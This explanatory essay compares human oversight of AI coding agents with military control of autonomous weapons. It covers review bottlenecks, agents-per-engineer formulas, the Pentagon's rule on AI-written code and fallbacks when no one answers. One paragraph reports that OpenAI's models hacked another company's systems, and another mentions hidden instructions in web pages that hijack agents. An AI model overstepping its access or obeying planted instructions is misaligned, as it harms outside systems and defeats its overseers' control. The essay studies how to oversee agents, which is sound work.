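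Over the previous six months, OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. This figure leaves out failed tasks, some of which may have needed more help than they got. It also doesn't distinguish answering a quick question from rescuing the project. The agents did little high-level planning. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that their success rates generally rose between January and July.

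### Do people and AI do better together?

Paul Scharre's case for the centaur assumed that a person and a machine together would outperform either alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs outperformed the better of the two when the person was stronger than the AI, and fell short when the AI was stronger. They also tended to fall short when making decisions and to do better when creating something.

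A likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the machine is wrong. People who are weaker at it overrule the machine's good advice and accept its bad advice. This fits the history of chess, where people stopped improving on the programs' play once the programs were good enough.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before agents could build a feature by themselves, so their averages are weak evidence about today's systems. Newer field studies don't settle the question, because they compare people with and without AI and don't measure what the agents would have achieved without the developers. He and colleagues cite one study in which experienced open-source developers worked 19 percent slower with AI, and another in which Microsoft engineers produced about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when they used it most. Their own study compares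 developers with their earlier selves. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, which found that most of the studies took place in laboratories.

The meta-analysis is still a useful warning about code review. If agents become better than their reviewers at finding bugs, a reviewer who hunts for bugs may add only delay. But the colleague in the shop example knew something about postage that the agent did not. Reviewers are more likely to remain useful for checking whether the software does what the business needs, so teams may do well to have them focus on that.

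### How many agents can one engineer direct?

The fan-out formula for fighter pilots also applies to engineers, though the times differ. Suppose an agent works alone for 40 minutes, and the engineer then spends 10 minutes reading the result and assigning the next job.

**Fan-out = 40/10 + 1 = 5**

If each agent also waits 10 minutes because the engineer is in a meeting or hasn't noticed that it has finished, the number falls.

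**Fan-out = 40/(10 + 10) + 1 = 3**

The table holds independent work at 40 minutes and varies the time the engineer spends on each result. The numbers of agents are rounded down to whole numbers.

| Engineer's time per change | Agents, with no waiting | Agents, with 10 minutes of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 21 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 2 |

An engineer can therefore direct many more agents by reading less of what they write. Mistakes missed by skimming 20 changes may not surface for months, and the engineer will look very productive until then. A pilot who gave four drones too little attention might notice the problem within minutes.

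The formula also leaves out the colleague who reviews the change. In the first example, five agents together finish a change every 10 minutes. If the colleague also needs 10 minutes to review each one, they keep two people fully occupied, so the team manages only two and a half agents per person.

Longer independent work by software agents raises fan-out less than it would with drones. A drone can search a coastline for twice as long without needing an order twice as long afterwards, but an agent that writes code for 80 minutes instead of 40 may produce twice as much to read. If the review then takes 20 minutes, fan-out is still five (80/20 + 1). This limits the benefit of more capable agents, at least while people read the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR test in which the model Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours. Few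 people could review that much work in ten minutes.

According to Gear Live (2026), OpenAI's agents logged about 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human work, and a growing share of the company's researchers ran four or more agents at once. These figures are close to the middle row of the table, but they don't measure how carefully anyone read the results.

Waiting matters less for software than for aircraft. An agent burns no fuel after it finishes, and its change can usually sit overnight. But changes can pile up waiting for review. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had this problem when human review became the slowest part of its process. The company called it an example of Amdahl's law, a computing rule about how much speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole. If a feature takes eight hours to write and two to review, even instant writing makes the whole job only five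 times faster.

### The Pentagon's rule on AI-written code

Military programmers use these tools too, and since 8 September 2026 they have had a rule about them. It is in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The instruction encourages AI-assisted programming and sets these conditions:

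- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- AI-generated code counts as "unverified input", and must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write.
- Developers remain fully accountable for code that they produce with AI.
- Teams must record which models and versions they used, and train the appropriate members in common weaknesses of AI-generated code.

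Human approval of critical changes is a minimum, so a military organisation can demand more. For other changes, the instruction requires a review but doesn't clearly require a human to do it. The instruction doesn't cover research and prototype software until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. By then, agents may have written much of the code without anyone following the rule.

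The software instruction requires a person to approve each critical change. In this respect it is stricter than the Pentagon's weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The difference makes sense, because a programmer usually has time to read a change and an air defence crew may not have time to review a shot.

The instruction's section on AI sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of changes per reviewer. A developer could comply by glancing at the code, and would then be accountable for anything they missed. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads the section as suggesting that personnel could be "on the hook if things go badly". Holding developers accountable is fair if they had time to read the code, but not if they had to approve 40 changes in a morning.

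Developers at the Navy's surface warfare centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. At the company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, 85 percent of pull requests were eventually merged. The figures aren't directly comparable, because developers usually discard some bad code before submitting a pull request. But the Dahlgren figure shows that people with clear authority to reject code and a reason to be careful can still use that authority.

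### Deciding who approves what

The Defense Science Board's advice to divide work function by function transfers easily to software. A team can require two human approvals for payment code and none for a spelling correction on a help page. The Pentagon's instruction takes this approach, and He and colleagues likewise advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

Patriot suggests how this could go wrong, because the computer's classification determined which rules its crews followed. If software sorts code changes into risky and routine, a risky change mislabelled as routine can go through without any human review. The software might label the shop's new feature a change to the account page, which needs no approval, even though the feature affects what customers pay. People should therefore set the categories themselves and regularly read a few of the changes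 that the software labelled routine.

Software teams also lack a chain of command. When an Apache crew wanted a Gray Eagle's camera, it asked a particular operator, who could refuse. A code reviewer is often a colleague of equal rank, whose own output the company may also measure. At the company in the study, the chief technology officer had made merged pull requests the measure of success, so a reviewer who sent work back lowered the team's count. A team that wants reviewers to reject bad work has to give them time to do so and stop measuring them mainly on how much they approve.

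### A veto that can wait

The Patriot and Lavender cases are both reasons to measure whether people have time to use a veto, not just whether they have one. Code reviewers usually have time, since they can put off a decision until the next day. If they approve a bad change, the team can often restore the previous version.

The shortage in software is therefore mainly one of attention, and time is a poor measure of that. A better test would be to plant known bugs in some changes, as airports test screeners with fake weapons, and count how many the reviewers find. The team would have to remove the bugs before release. A high rejection rate can't replace this test, since even Dahlgren's 70 percent doesn't show how many faults were in the other 30 percent.

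Some mistakes can't be undone, however much time a reviewer has. An agent with access to live systems might delete customer records, publish a password or send money to the wrong account. These actions take seconds, so people have to prevent them beforehand, by withholding access or requiring approval. Anthropic's automated monitor blocks actions before they happen because no person could check a billion decisions a month. For this small class of actions, software teams are in nearly the same position as an air defence crew, and control the machine mainly by deciding in advance what it may do.

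### When nobody answers

A coding agent may need an answer from its engineer while the engineer is asleep. Like a drone that has lost its link or a Waymo car in a queue for help, it needs instructions for what to do without one.

The agent should usually stop, because it is working on a separate copy of the code and leaving that copy unfinished overnight does no harm. But if it stops halfway through moving the shop's orders from an old database to a new one, the orders will be split between the two, and the warehouse may lose track of them. For jobs like this, the engineer should decide before starting whether an interrupted agent finishes the move or reverses it.

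The military argument for autonomy is much weaker for software agents. An air force may need a drone that can carry on alone when an enemy jams its link to the operator. Software engineers don't face that threat, so a software company seldom needs an agent that works unsupervised for days, although it may find one cheaper.

Software agents do face hostile outsiders, who can hide instructions in the web pages or borrowed code that the agents read. Agents can also cause harm themselves. Ghaffary reports that in 2026 OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was still in contact with those agents but learned too late that it needed to stop them, so a plan for a broken link would not have helped. Closer monitoring and a way to cut off the agents' access without their cooperation might have.

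### Learning how the agents fail

Hawley wanted Patriot crews to recognise when their system was wrong, and Wood wants military AI to have handlers who know how it fails. Software teams can learn how their systems fail more easily than soldiers can. An engineer may see several agent mistakes in a day, most of them harmless, and can test a new agent on last year's hardest bugs to see what it gets wrong.

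Experience seems to change how people supervise. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (ypyl, 2026) summarises an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions with Claude Code. Experienced users gave the agent more autonomy but also monitored it actively. This is more encouraging than the pattern at the Patriot batteries, where familiarity mostly led to trust. The analysis doesn't prove that experience makes people better supervisors, because those who stay with the tool may have been more careful to begin with.

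Outside information about failures is harder to find for software agents than for weapons. A new missile system goes through formal testing, and the Pentagon's testing office published its doubts about the Apache's drone link. Companies that sell agents usually have no comparable obligation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 leading agents and found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations. Each team therefore has to discover many failures itself, and a model update can make what it has learned out of date.

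Reviewers may also lose practice. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that long reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to judge its output, as Bainbridge argued earlier about control rooms. Reviewing code is itself a kind of practice, so the danger is smaller for engineers who read closely. It is greater for new engineers, who may never have written much code by hand. A team could reserve some coding for them, though that work would take longer.

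### What a software team depends on

A software team can come to depend on its agents as much as a headquarters with only 20 targeting staff would depend on Maven, even while every rule about human approval stays in force.

The company that He and colleagues studied had made part of this shift by April 2026. Agents are central by the output test, since they wrote about 90 percent of the pull requests. People are still central by the limits test, because their attention determines how many changes get a careful review. The result of the loss test is less worrying than it is for the headquarters. If the agents disappeared, the company's existing software would keep running, and its engineers could go back to writing code themselves, probably at about half the speed. The company had not cut its staff to match the agents' output, and its number of active developers had grown by about half, judging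 by the difference between total output and output per person.

Companies can also replace a supplier more easily than an army can replace a weapon in the middle of a war. This company dropped Cursor, its first main AI coding tool, in February 2026, about seven months after its first recorded use of Claude Code. It depends on having a capable agent, but not on a particular one. The cost of that dependence can still rise quickly. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, mostly because developers used it much more.

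A company's knowledge of its own code is harder to replace. In April 2026, each developer submitted about 14 pull requests that no human reviewed. AI wrote most of these, and most were probably merged into the shared code. After a few years, the product may contain code that no employee has ever read. If the agents then failed, or kept making the same mistake, the engineers would still have the authority to fix the code but might not understand it well enough. A team could check for this by switching its agents off for a day and asking people to repair a few faults by hand.
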